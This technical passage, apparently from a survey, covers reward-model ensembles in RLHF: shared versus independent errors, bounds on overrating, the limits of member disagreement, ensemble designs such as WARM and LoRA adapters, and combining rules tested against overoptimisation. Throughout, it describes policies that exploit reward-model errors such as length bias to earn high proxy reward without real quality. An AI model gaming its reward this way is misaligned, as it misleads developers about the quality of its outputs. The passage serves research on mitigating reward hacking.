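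For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean error, so the bound depends directly on the effective number of members. The next table uses K = 64 and σ² = 1. Its last two rows go beyond the bound by applying Arbuzov's formula for the winner's curse to the mean score. They assume that quality also has variance 1 and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The average answer has quality 0, and the best of 64 answers has quality 2.34 on average.

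| | One model | Five members, ρ = 0.5 | Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | Five members, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the error, v | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Upper bound on overrating | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| Expected overrating | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Expected quality of the chosen answer | 1.66 | 1.85 | 1.91 | 2.14 |

Five reward models with independent errors do better than any number of reward models whose errors correlate at 0.5. The correlated ensemble still improves on a single model, and it reduces overrating by more than it raises quality.

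Searching more candidates can cancel the improvement from averaging. With ρ = 0.5, the bound for five members returns to the single model's 2.88 when K rises from 64 to 1,024. For an ensemble of unlimited size, it returns to 2.88 at K = 4,096. If the errors were independent, the bound for five members would not reach 2.88 until K was about a billion.

Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss of quality, meaning how much worse the chosen answer is than the best candidate. This bound is 2√(2v · log K), twice the bound on overrating, because the ensemble may underrate the best answer as well as overrate the chosen one. Both bounds were loose in simulations with normal errors, which covered 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K. The average overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

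The bounds can fail if extreme errors are common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a number θ to describe how quickly large errors become rare. It is 2 for errors with tails like those of a normal distribution and lower for heavier tails. The largest of K errors grows in proportion to (log K)^(1/θ). Going from 64 candidates to 4,096 doubles log K, so the largest error grows by 41% when θ = 2 but quadruples when θ = 0.5.

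*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether optimisation works can depend on the tails of the reward model's error distribution. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy's quality keeps rising as developers weaken the KL penalty, provided quality has no upper limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the reference model and being no better than it. The scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

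An averaged score is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors. If one of five ensemble members overrates an answer by 50 points and the other four score it correctly, the mean still overrates it by 10, which is probably enough to rank it first. More conservative rules, such as taking the lowest score, are meant to prevent this.

A more basic difficulty is that v and ρ describe errors on a particular set of answers, and training changes the answers. Suppose all five members share a length slope of 0.6 points per 100 words, and each also has independent errors with variance 1, unrelated to length. If the reference model's answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 20 words, the shared error has a variance of 0.014, and the effective number of members is 4.7. If the standard deviation rises to 100 words, the shared variance for the same reward models becomes 0.36, and the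 effective number drops to 2.4. An ensemble whose errors look nearly independent on the reference model's answers may therefore have much more correlated errors on the answers a policy finds during training. Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to searches that choose new candidates based on earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred on zero and light-tailed throughout. They warn that repeated policy training can break this condition.

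### What disagreement cannot reveal

Developers can see how much the members of an ensemble disagree without knowing the true quality of any answer. It is tempting to use disagreement as a warning that the score is unreliable. For one answer, it is the variance of the scores across members:

D(x,y) = (1/J) · Σ_j [r_j(x,y) − R(x,y)]²

Both r_j and R contain the quality q and the shared error c, so subtracting one from the other cancels them. Under the assumptions above, and with each member's constant offset for the prompt removed, the average disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J−1)/J. Adding the variance of the mean error gives σ², the members' error variance. Averaging therefore removes the part of this variance that is visible as disagreement and leaves the invisible part in the mean.

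Two ensembles can therefore have the same low disagreement but very different errors after averaging. Five members with σ² = 0.1 and no correlation have an average disagreement of 0.08, and the variance of their mean error is 0.02. Five members with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9 also have an average disagreement of 0.08, but the variance of their mean error is 0.92, which is 46 times as large. High disagreement can be equally misleading because the members' errors may cancel when averaged.

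No analysis of the scores alone can separate a bias that every member shares from real quality. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any function h of the answer that averages zero, adding it to the quality and subtracting it from every member's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, suppose every member gives 0.6 extra points per 100 words. Each extra 100 words might make an answer 0.6 points better, or they might add nothing and all the members might be biased. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

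That evidence may be human judgements, a program that checks answers, or some known structure in the task. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so two language models that both accept both claims must share an error, which can be found without labelling the claims. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In tests on open models, after correcting for a general tendency to answer yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. The check would miss length bias, since a reward model can favour long answers without contradicting itself.

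Outside evidence also contains errors. Researchers often measure the members' errors against a stronger reward model, which they treat as the standard of quality. If that model's scores contain independent noise, the same noise enters every member's measured error and looks like shared error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with four members and ρ = 0.5, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. When the standard had an error variance of 1, the measured variance was 1.626, and the apparent effective number of members would fall from 1.6 to about 1.2. Using two standards with independent errors brought the estimate to 0.623.

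Independent standards are hard to find for open-ended work. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly towards opposite orders. A standard that shares the ensemble members' bias makes their shared error look smaller than it is.

Disagreement may still be useful for finding ambiguous prompts or choosing which answers people should label. Afrin and Shihab used it to choose training prompts for DPO. In three pairs of training runs, a separate reward model scored the resulting policies 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 points higher than policies trained on randomly chosen prompts. The 95% interval for the average difference, from −0.023 to 0.069, is too wide to show whether the method helps.

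### Where a growing ensemble leads

The variance formula describes scores, but developers care about the resulting policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues connect the two. They treat the members as independent draws from one distribution of reward models, such as runs of the same training procedure with different random seeds. Let r̄(x,y) be the average score over that distribution, and R_n the mean score of n members. They find that, with the same KL weight, the expected gap in gold reward between the optimal policies for R_n and r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows.

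A growing ensemble therefore leads to the best policy possible at that KL weight if r̄ equals the gold reward, but to the policy that best exploits the bias if r̄ is biased. The theorem holds however large the shared error is, where the shared error is the difference between r̄ and the gold reward. With reward models like those in Ensemble B, adding members brings the policy closer to one trained on a score that adds about 0.6 points for every 100 extra words.

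The proof has two steps. It first shows that two similar reward functions r and s produce policies with similar gold rewards:

|gold reward under r − gold reward under s| ≤ C · SD(gold reward) · RMS(r − s)

Here SD is the standard deviation and RMS is the root-mean-square difference, both measured on the reference model's answers. The second step uses the fact that the mean of n independent draws lies at a typical distance proportional to 1/√n from the mean of their distribution. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many members.

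The constant C limits the theorem's guarantee for a small ensemble. If no reward is larger than B in absolute value, C is at most exp(2B/β)/β. With B = 1, that is about 7 when β = 1 but nearly five billion when β = 0.1. This is a worst case, and real policies may converge much faster. But at a weak KL penalty the theorem gives no useful guarantee for five or ten members, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles. The theorem is useful because it identifies the limit to which the policies converge. Adding members cannot change r̄, so a developer with a biased r̄ has to change the distribution that the members come from or correct the bias directly.

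### An audit of five reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested how much averaging helps with five open reward models. Three were built on DeBERTa (an older and smaller type of language model), one on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. They evaluated all 31 possible ensembles, from single models to the full five. Every ensemble chose from the same answers, up to 32 for each of 320 school maths problems, written by SmolLM2, a very small language model with 360 million parameters. Maths problems have known solutions, so they could measure quality without another reward model. They used 200 of the problems to fit and calibrate the methods and kept 120 for the final test.

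Choosing answers by the mean score of all five ensemble members gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single member did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The mean score also overrated the chosen answers less, and this difference was larger and statistically much clearer. As the theory predicts, overrating fell by more than quality rose.

Afrin and Shihab also compared the plain mean with five alternatives, using the full set of members and 32 candidates. The alternatives included using only the member that had done best on the earlier problems, taking the lowest score, subtracting a penalty for disagreement, and weighting members by how their errors varied together. The mean chose correct answers on 12 of the 120 test problems and the alternatives on 9 to 13, and no alternative differed significantly from the mean.

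These counts are low because only 3% of SmolLM2's answers were correct, and for most problems all 32 were wrong. The mean found a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although one was available for about 37%. With so few problems that can separate the methods, the audit could easily miss a useful difference between two rules. It also covered a single task, used best-of-n with no policy training, and did not measure length bias. The audit is decent evidence that averaging helps a little, but it only weakly supports the claim that the choice of rule does not matter.

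An earlier experiment by Afrin and Shihab covered more varied conditions but measured quality less reliably, using a separate reward model based on Llama. With answers from SmolLM2, going from one ensemble member to four cut overrating by 33% but cut the loss of quality relative to the best candidate by only 10%. With answers from a small Qwen model, the reductions were 46% and 16%. The effective number of members in the four-member ensemble was about 1.5, although noise in the Llama model's scores may have made the members' errors look more alike than they were.

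Afrin and Shihab tried to turn the theory into a guarantee that a developer could calculate from labelled data. On the maths problems, they estimated the variance of the mean error from 80 pairs of answers. The estimate was typically about 0.02, but the safety margin for having so few pairs was about 0.61, so the guarantee ruled out nothing. They calculated that a useful guarantee would need roughly 100,000 pairs. For an ensemble of ordinary size, it is far easier to observe that averaging has helped than to certify how much error remains.

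## How to build reward models that err differently

Averaging reward models helps most when they make different errors, and how much their errors differ depends on how the developer builds them. Two reward models may differ only in their last layer, or they may have been trained separately from the start of pretraining. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most expensive for a developer who trains every member of the ensemble. A "pass" is one run of an answer through a full-sized network.

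| What differs between members | What members share | Training cost for k members | Scoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer (head) | The rest of the network, preference data | About one run | About one pass |
| Low-rank adapter and head | Original network weights, preference data | One network and k small adapters | Memory for about one network, up to k passes |
| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained model, preference data | k runs | k passes |
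| Sample of the preference data | Pretrained model, annotators | k runs, shorter if the samples are small | k passes |
| Pretraining run | Architecture, preference data, usually the pretraining text | k pretraining runs and k fine-tuning runs | k passes |
| Model family | Often the preference data and much of the pretraining text | k fine-tuning runs, or none with published reward models | One pass through each model |

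### Several heads on one network

The smallest ensemble puts k heads on one network, so each member computes its own score w·h from the same activations h. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, put its size at M + kL parameters, where the network has M and each head has L. Training k separate reward models takes k(M + L). A head on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has only about 4,000 weights, so each extra member adds very little to the total.

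Averaging linear heads achieves nothing that a single linear head could not, because the mean of w₁·h, …, w_k·h is w̄·h, where w̄ is the average of the heads' weights. If the network is frozen, the heads' scores also tend to differ little on the training data. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in w, so heads that train for long enough on the same pairs converge on the same score differences for those pairs. Their scores can still differ on answers with features that the training data lack.

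*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, uses small nonlinear heads. To preserve disagreement between them, it penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting point. The heads then agree where fitting the data requires it and differ elsewhere.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a shared network together with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The lowest of several linear scores is not a linear score, so this design can compute rewards that a single head cannot. They compared it with a single reward model and with three separate ones, in a proxy-and-gold experiment with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. The policy and proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model, from the same OPT family, had 6.7 billion.

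With the single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three heads and the three separate models both did better and reached similar gold rewards. The shared network needed one pass through the preference data, while each separate model needed three, or nine in total. When the separate models trained for only one pass each, the policy still overoptimised. These results are averages over three seeds per method.

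Disagreement between reward heads may be less informative when they share a network. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on summarisation in which disagreement between heads was only weakly related to error. They suspect that the method suits more varied tasks better, and that many more than three heads may add noise instead of useful differences.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and d columns, it learns two thin matrices, A with r rows and d columns and B with d rows and r columns, and replaces W₀ with

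W = W₀ + BA

An ensemble can keep one copy of the network in memory and add a small adapter for each member. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The saving in time is smaller than the saving in memory, because adapters throughout the network change its internal activations, so each member needs its own forward pass.

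Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that random starting values alone left the ensemble members too similar. LoRA sets B, one of each adapter's two matrices, to zero at the start, so every adapter initially leaves the network unchanged. They therefore added a term to the training objective to make the adapters differ more.

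For each adapted layer, they stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with Nr rows. If the members have identical A matrices, the stack has a rank of at most r, meaning at most r independent rows. If all the rows are independent, the rank is Nr. Rank is hard to optimise directly because it changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth substitute. For one layer, it maximises

Σ log σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)) + λ · ‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F

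R is the members' mean score, A now stands for the stacked matrix, and λ sets the strength of the diversity term. The nuclear norm ‖A‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it scales inputs along each of its independent directions. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Dividing by ‖A‖_F prevents training from increasing the diversity term simply by making the weights larger.

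Suppose each member's A has r perpendicular rows of length one. The ratio is √r if all N members are identical, and √(Nr) if every member's rows are also perpendicular to every other member's. With five members, the ratio is √5, or about 2.24, times as large in the second case as in the first.

This term makes the members' parameters differ, but not necessarily their errors. Matrix A determines which directions in the network's activations a member can use. Two members may use different directions that both carry information about length, and the objective does not stop both from rewarding length.

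Zhai and colleagues tested ensembles of five adapters on two tasks. On dialogues with human labels, a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 reward model with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 68.5%. An ordinary LoRA ensemble reached 71.0%, and adding the diversity term raised this to 72.0%. On Reddit summaries, with a much smaller OPT model, the fully fine-tuned model reached 69.4%, and the ensembles reached 69.7% both with and without the diversity term.

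The diversity term had a clearer effect on disagreement. In the ordinary ensemble, disagreement rose quickly until the policy's KL divergence from the reference model reached about 50. Beyond that, it did little to distinguish good answers from those of an overoptimised policy, and overoptimisation appeared between about 50 and 100. With the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually over the whole range. A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimised. Overoptimisation disappeared only when Zhai and colleagues subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

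The Llama ensemble trained about 88 million parameters, equal to 1.25% of the number in the network, whereas fine-tuning five full copies would train 35 billion. Computing the nuclear norm adds some training time.

Zhang and colleagues compared adapters with the other designs in three-member ensembles built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters alone worked poorly because the network had never learned to predict rewards. So they first fine-tuned the whole network with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on another. This makes the adapters more accurate, but all the members start from the same reward-trained network and inherit any bias it learned in the first stage.

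In best-of-n tests with up to 200 answers, judged by GPT-4, the adapters and the separate reward models did best. With PPO, the adapters scored 4.35 (±0.12) on a benchmark of two-turn conversations and the linear heads scored 4.20 (±0.10), a difference too small to settle which is better. Zhang and colleagues write that they could not run PPO with separate reward models because they would have had to load several at once, yet their results include a score of 4.16 for that design.

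Larger adapters can make ensemble members differ more. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of policies, not reward models, with adapters only in the last layer, so the members share most of the computation. Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 consistently increased the differences between the members' output distributions. The same may hold for reward models, but larger differences between outputs do not guarantee less correlated errors.

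### Separate training runs

The standard ensemble, used by Coste and colleagues, consists of reward models fine-tuned separately with different random seeds. The seed typically determines the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training examples, while the pretrained network, answer pairs and labels stay the same. Separate seeds therefore help with errors that vary between runs, such as when one model memorises a wrong label that another does not. They help much less when every model learns the same preference from the data or inherits a quirk of the shared base model. Members can then "herd toward the same flawed preferences", as Monteiro Paes and colleagues put it.

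Developers can add variation by training each member on a different sample of the preference data. In bootstrapping, each member's sample is drawn at random, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. *POETS* uses a version that gives each example a random weight from a Poisson distribution. With a mean weight of one, about 37% of the examples get zero weight for a given member. This reweighting proved important for keeping the policies in the ensemble different.

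Training each member on non-overlapping data would make the members differ more but leave each with less data. If achievable gains grow with √log M for M comparisons, as in the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the loss may be modest. Splitting 100,000 comparisons among five members would leave each with 20,000 but reduce √log M by only 7%.

However the data is randomly sampled, it comes from the same annotators, so reward models trained on different samples can all learn the same length bias. Splitting the data by annotator could make the models' errors differ more. In *WARM*, a study of weight averaging, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) suggest combining reward models trained on different groups of annotators. This would help with length bias only if the groups differed in their preferences about length.

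Separate pretraining runs also change the representations that the reward models build on. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work that found ensembles more effective when their members came from different pretraining seeds. This takes a great deal of compute, since a developer must repeat the most compute-intensive stage of training for every member. The members may still have been pretrained on the same text, and they usually learn from the same preference data.

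Ensemble members from different model families can differ in architecture, pretraining text and tokenizer. If suitable reward models are already public, using them can be cheaper than training new ones, although the developer still has to run every model and put their scores on a common scale. Models from different families may still share training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found common biases in reward models from two families, all trained on the same preference data.

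### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Separate reward models are expensive to use because every member must score every answer. WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, avoids this cost by averaging the members' parameters into a single model. If φ₁, …, φ_k are the parameters of k fine-tuned reward models, it uses

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_k)/k

Averaging the weights of unrelated neural networks would normally fail. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so averaging their weights would combine units that compute different things. Fine-tuning from the same pretrained model usually keeps the units aligned and the parameters close together. Ramé and colleagues found that the averaged model was at least as accurate as its members were on average, a property called linear mode connectivity. This property does not hold for networks trained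 from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights.

When the parameters are close together, averaging them gives almost the same result as averaging scores. Near the average parameters φ̄, the score of member j is approximately

r(φ_j) ≈ r(φ̄) + g · (φ_j − φ̄)

where g is the gradient of the score at φ̄. The differences φ_j − φ̄ add up to zero, so the second term vanishes from the mean and leaves r(φ̄), the score of the averaged model. What remains depends on the squares of the distances between members. WARM therefore needs members that differ enough to make different errors but are close enough to average.

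Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer model to explain how averaging scores differs from averaging parameters. A reward model has to detect a feature in its first layer and use it in its second. If a training run learns the feature with probability p, averaging scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, because a fraction p of the members both detect and use it. Averaging parameters scales each layer's contribution by p, so the feature's weight becomes proportional to p². A feature that only one run in five learns keeps 20% of its weight under score averaging but only 4% under parameter averaging.

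Averaging the parameters of several reward models, as WARM does, suppresses features that individual runs learn by chance, but it can make a shared bias relatively stronger. Suppose every run learns to reward length, only half learn to recognise a sound argument, and both features are equally strong when learned. Averaging scores gives length twice the weight of argument quality, and averaging parameters gives it four times the weight. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that features do not overlap. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies mainly on length, WARM will probably do so too.

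Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned ten small PaLM reward models to rank summaries of Reddit posts, using preference labels from a larger PaLM model. The runs used different data orders, learning rates and rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Some runs also started from different checkpoints of the same supervised training, a technique the researchers call Baklava. They ranked the ten models by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries from other policies, then averaged the best two, six or ten.

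Averaging the weights of two ensemble members and averaging their scores gave very similar accuracy on new summaries, in both cases less than a percentage point better than the individual members. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging and was slightly more accurate on new summaries.

The effect on policy training was larger. Ramé and colleagues used a larger PaLM reward model as a control, and the reward it gave the policy rose at first and later collapsed. Averaging the parameters of more members delayed the collapse, although going from six members to ten did not raise the peak. With two members, weight averaging (WARM) beat score averaging. They did not test score averaging with more members because it needed too much compute, so the advantage of six-member WARM over the two-member score average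 is partly due to its larger number of members.

The best policy trained with WARM, using six averaged members, won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single reward model. The judge was the same large PaLM model that had labelled the training data, prompted in the same way. The result therefore shows that WARM followed that model's preferences more reliably, but not whether it reduced any bias in them, such as a liking for long summaries.

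Later work supports weight averaging as a substitute for averaging scores that takes less compute. *Merge and Guide* (2025) tests it on value models, which predict reward while a language model is still writing and steer its choice of words. The merged value model closely matched the ensemble on several trade-offs between objectives, though it did better in one case and slightly worse in another.

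### Merging experts within one model

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, create variation inside a single training run. They use a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Each expert starts as a copy of the same block from a supervised model. One shared expert is always active, and the router chooses two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preference data, Fu and Xue merge the eight experts in each layer into one:

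Θ_merged = αΘ₀ + (1 − α)(v₁Θ₁ + … + v₇Θ₇)

Here Θ₀ contains the parameters of the shared expert, Θ₁ to Θ₇ contain those of the other experts, and the weights v₁ to v₇ add up to one. Fu and Xue set α to 0.75 and learn v₁ to v₇ from 1,000 preference pairs, with the rest of the model frozen. The resulting model has the same size and speed as an ordinary reward model.

The method was compared with ensembles of four separately seeded reward models, all built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. GPT-4.1 nano judged the resulting policies against one trained on the ensemble's mean score. The policy from the version with six active experts won 22.0% of comparisons, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The policy from the version with four active experts won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Overall, the method performed roughly as well as a mean-score ensemble.

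The single-model baselines were weak. On pairs testing helpfulness, the ordinary TinyLlama reward model was only 44.6% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing. The ensemble's mean score reached 55.0%, and the merged model with six active experts reached 57.6%. The gold model in the PPO experiments learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so the rise in gold reward could partly reflect a bias they share.

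Merging did not remove overoptimization either. With six active experts, gold reward peaked higher with the merged model than with the unmerged one but then declined, while with the unmerged model it generally kept rising. The results also depended on α. With α at 0.1, gold reward fell late in training as proxy reward rose, and with α at 0.9, final gold reward was the lowest of the four settings tested.

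### What the designs cost and who uses them

Fu and Xue also measured how long the TinyLlama designs take to train and to score a batch of 32 answers on the same hardware.

| | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.0 hour | 382 ms |
| Four separate reward models | 4.0 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Mixture of experts, unmerged | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Mixture of experts, merged | 2.0 hours | 382 ms |

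Scoring compute can matter more than training compute because reinforcement learning calls the reward model for every sampled answer. WARM needs as many training runs as an ordinary ensemble, but it merges the members into one model and so scores as fast as a single model. However, the developer loses the members' separate scores and can no longer measure how much they disagree. Members with different architectures cannot be merged this way.

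The starting model may matter more than the choice of method. *RewardUQ* compares several ensemble and Bayesian methods on accuracy and calibration, and finds that model size and initialisation have the largest effects. It suggests that most earlier studies, which started from general pretrained models, would have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling. However, ensemble members that all start from the same tuned model would inherit its biases.

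Google DeepMind trained its released Gemma 3 models partly with an improved version of WARM, which averages the weights of reward models trained on human feedback (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Training also used rewards from running code and checking answers to maths problems, so Gemma 3's performance cannot show how much weight averaging contributed. Other developers have used simpler methods, such as the single reward model in Rufus-Air.

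## Rules for combining scores and what they achieved

A large enough error in one member's score can still decide which answer has the highest mean score. Developers have therefore tried rules that ignore unusually high scores or lower an answer's score when the members' scores for it diverge.

### Five rules and one example

The mean R gives every member equal weight. The median is the middle score, so one wildly wrong member out of five has little influence on it. The minimum, also called worst-case optimisation, overrates an answer only if every member does. The other two rules subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Disagreement, D, is the variance of the members' scores. One rule subtracts the standard deviation, √D. The other, also called uncertainty-weighted optimisation, subtracts λD, where the developer chooses the weight λ.

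Suppose five members score three answers to the same prompt. Answer A is decent. Answer B is worse, but the first member badly overrates it. Answer C is poor, but all five members overrate it.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 5.0, 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
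| Minimum | 1.90 | 1.40 | 3.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.80 | 3.94 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 1.22 | 4.00 |

The mean picks B over A, although four of the five members score A higher. The other four rules pick A. If C is also available, every rule picks C, because the members' scores for it hardly differ and even the lowest is too high.

### Giving the scores a common zero and scale

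The example assumes that a score of 2.0 means the same thing for every member. Bradley-Terry training does not ensure this, because it allows all of a member's scores for a prompt to be shifted by an arbitrary constant. These constants never change the ranking of responses by mean score, but if they differ between members, the median and minimum become meaningless, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*.

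If the first member's scores for this prompt were all three points lower, it would still score B three points above A. But its score for A would now be −1.0, and the minimum would pick B, at 1.4. The variance penalty would also switch to B, by 1.58 to 0.68, because the first member would now be close to the others on B and far from them on A. The median would still pick A, but adding other constants to members' scores can change its choice too. For example, adding 10 to the original scores of two other members and subtracting 10 from those of the remaining two would make the first member's score the median for both answers, so B would win.

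Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

η · [r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)]²

This pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero without constraining their difference. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a text is toxic, have no arbitrary constant in their scores.

Policies trained with DPO can form an ensemble without separate reward models, because each policy implies a reward, β log(π/π_ref). The same problem arises with these implied rewards, so *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres each one by subtracting its average over answers to the same prompt in part of the dataset, then takes the minimum.

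Each ensemble member's scores can include an added constant that differs from prompt to prompt, so shifting and rescaling the scores once for the whole dataset does not remove it. Afrin and Shihab show that any remaining differences between the members' constants inflate the measured disagreement. In best-of-n or GRPO, developers can remove the constants by subtracting each member's average score over the sampled answers to a prompt.

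The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ must be halved to keep the same ranking. With a standard deviation penalty, λ can stay the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the mean.

### How cautious to be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula:

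R_β = −β log[(exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_J/β))/J]

R_β is the lowest value, over all possible weightings of the ensemble members, of an answer's weighted score plus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal ones. If β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights almost equal, and the result is the mean. If β is close to zero, almost all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. In between, R_β is approximately R − D/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

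The approximation is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but it can be poor otherwise. For answer B with β = 1, the full formula gives 1.71 and the variance penalty gives 1.22, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because one low score can dominate the full formula when β is small. But five members give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

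Hahami and colleagues suggest using the policy's KL weight as β so that developers need not tune λ separately, though they note that the two weights need not be equal. They did not test this by training a policy, and it could make the penalty very strong. At a KL weight of 0.01, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n.

A Bayesian version of the argument gives the same formula with both minus signs changed to plus signs, so uncertainty raises the score above the mean by about D/(2β) instead of lowering it. Developers choose the subtracting version because they expect training to push the policy towards the reward model's errors.

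### The first test against overoptimization

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in a proxy-and-gold experiment. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The starting policy generated two answers to each of about 46,000 prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as better. Human annotators often disagree on a quarter of such pairs or more, so the experiment also used a noisy version of the data with 25% of the labels swapped. Each ensemble had five proxies with different random seeds.

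The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules raised the final gold score above the average for a single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did with noisy labels, where its gold score peaked and then fell.

A percentage gain in gold score depends on where the scale's zero is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single proxies 57.8% of the time. Answers chosen by the variance penalty won 58.2% of the time, and those chosen by the minimum won 58.3%. The choice of rule therefore added very little to the benefit of using an ensemble in this test.

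The combining rule mattered more in PPO. With noisy labels and the smallest proxies, policies trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with those trained on single proxies, and policies trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%. With the largest proxies, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which also lowered the final gold score considerably.

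Disagreement among the ensemble members during training helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean, but rose by about 20% when the policy trained with a variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently let the policy move towards answers that some members overrated, and the penalty mostly prevented this.

Choosing the single proxy with the best validation result would not have prevented overoptimisation, because the proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did. The benefits of an ensemble persisted with larger proxies, more training data and 35% label noise. Adding a fourth member brought a noticeable improvement, but a fifth added little.

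In a sample answer about the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single proxy named the right airport but then repeated that it was a major hub until the answer ran out of space. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty gave shorter answers without the repetition. However, one placed the airport 43 miles from the city and the other placed it 70 miles to the east, when it is about 14 miles to the south.

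Coste and colleagues swapped some of their synthetic labels at random, so the wrong labels did not consistently favour long answers the way people's choices often do. Their experiment, like Gao and colleagues', also could not detect bias in the gold model. The experiment is good evidence that cautious rules help against errors that vary between training runs, but it does not test how they handle length bias. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences instead and found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

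### The price of caution

Ensemble members may disagree about an answer either because one of them overrates it or because the answer is good and unlike anything in the training data. Suppose answer D has a true quality of 3 and gets scores of 3.5, 2.5, 4.0, 1.8 and 3.2. Its mean is 3.0, compared with 2.0 for answer A, but its minimum is 1.8, compared with 1.9 for A. D therefore wins under the mean and A wins under the minimum. With the variance penalty, D wins at λ = 0.5 and A wins at λ = 2.

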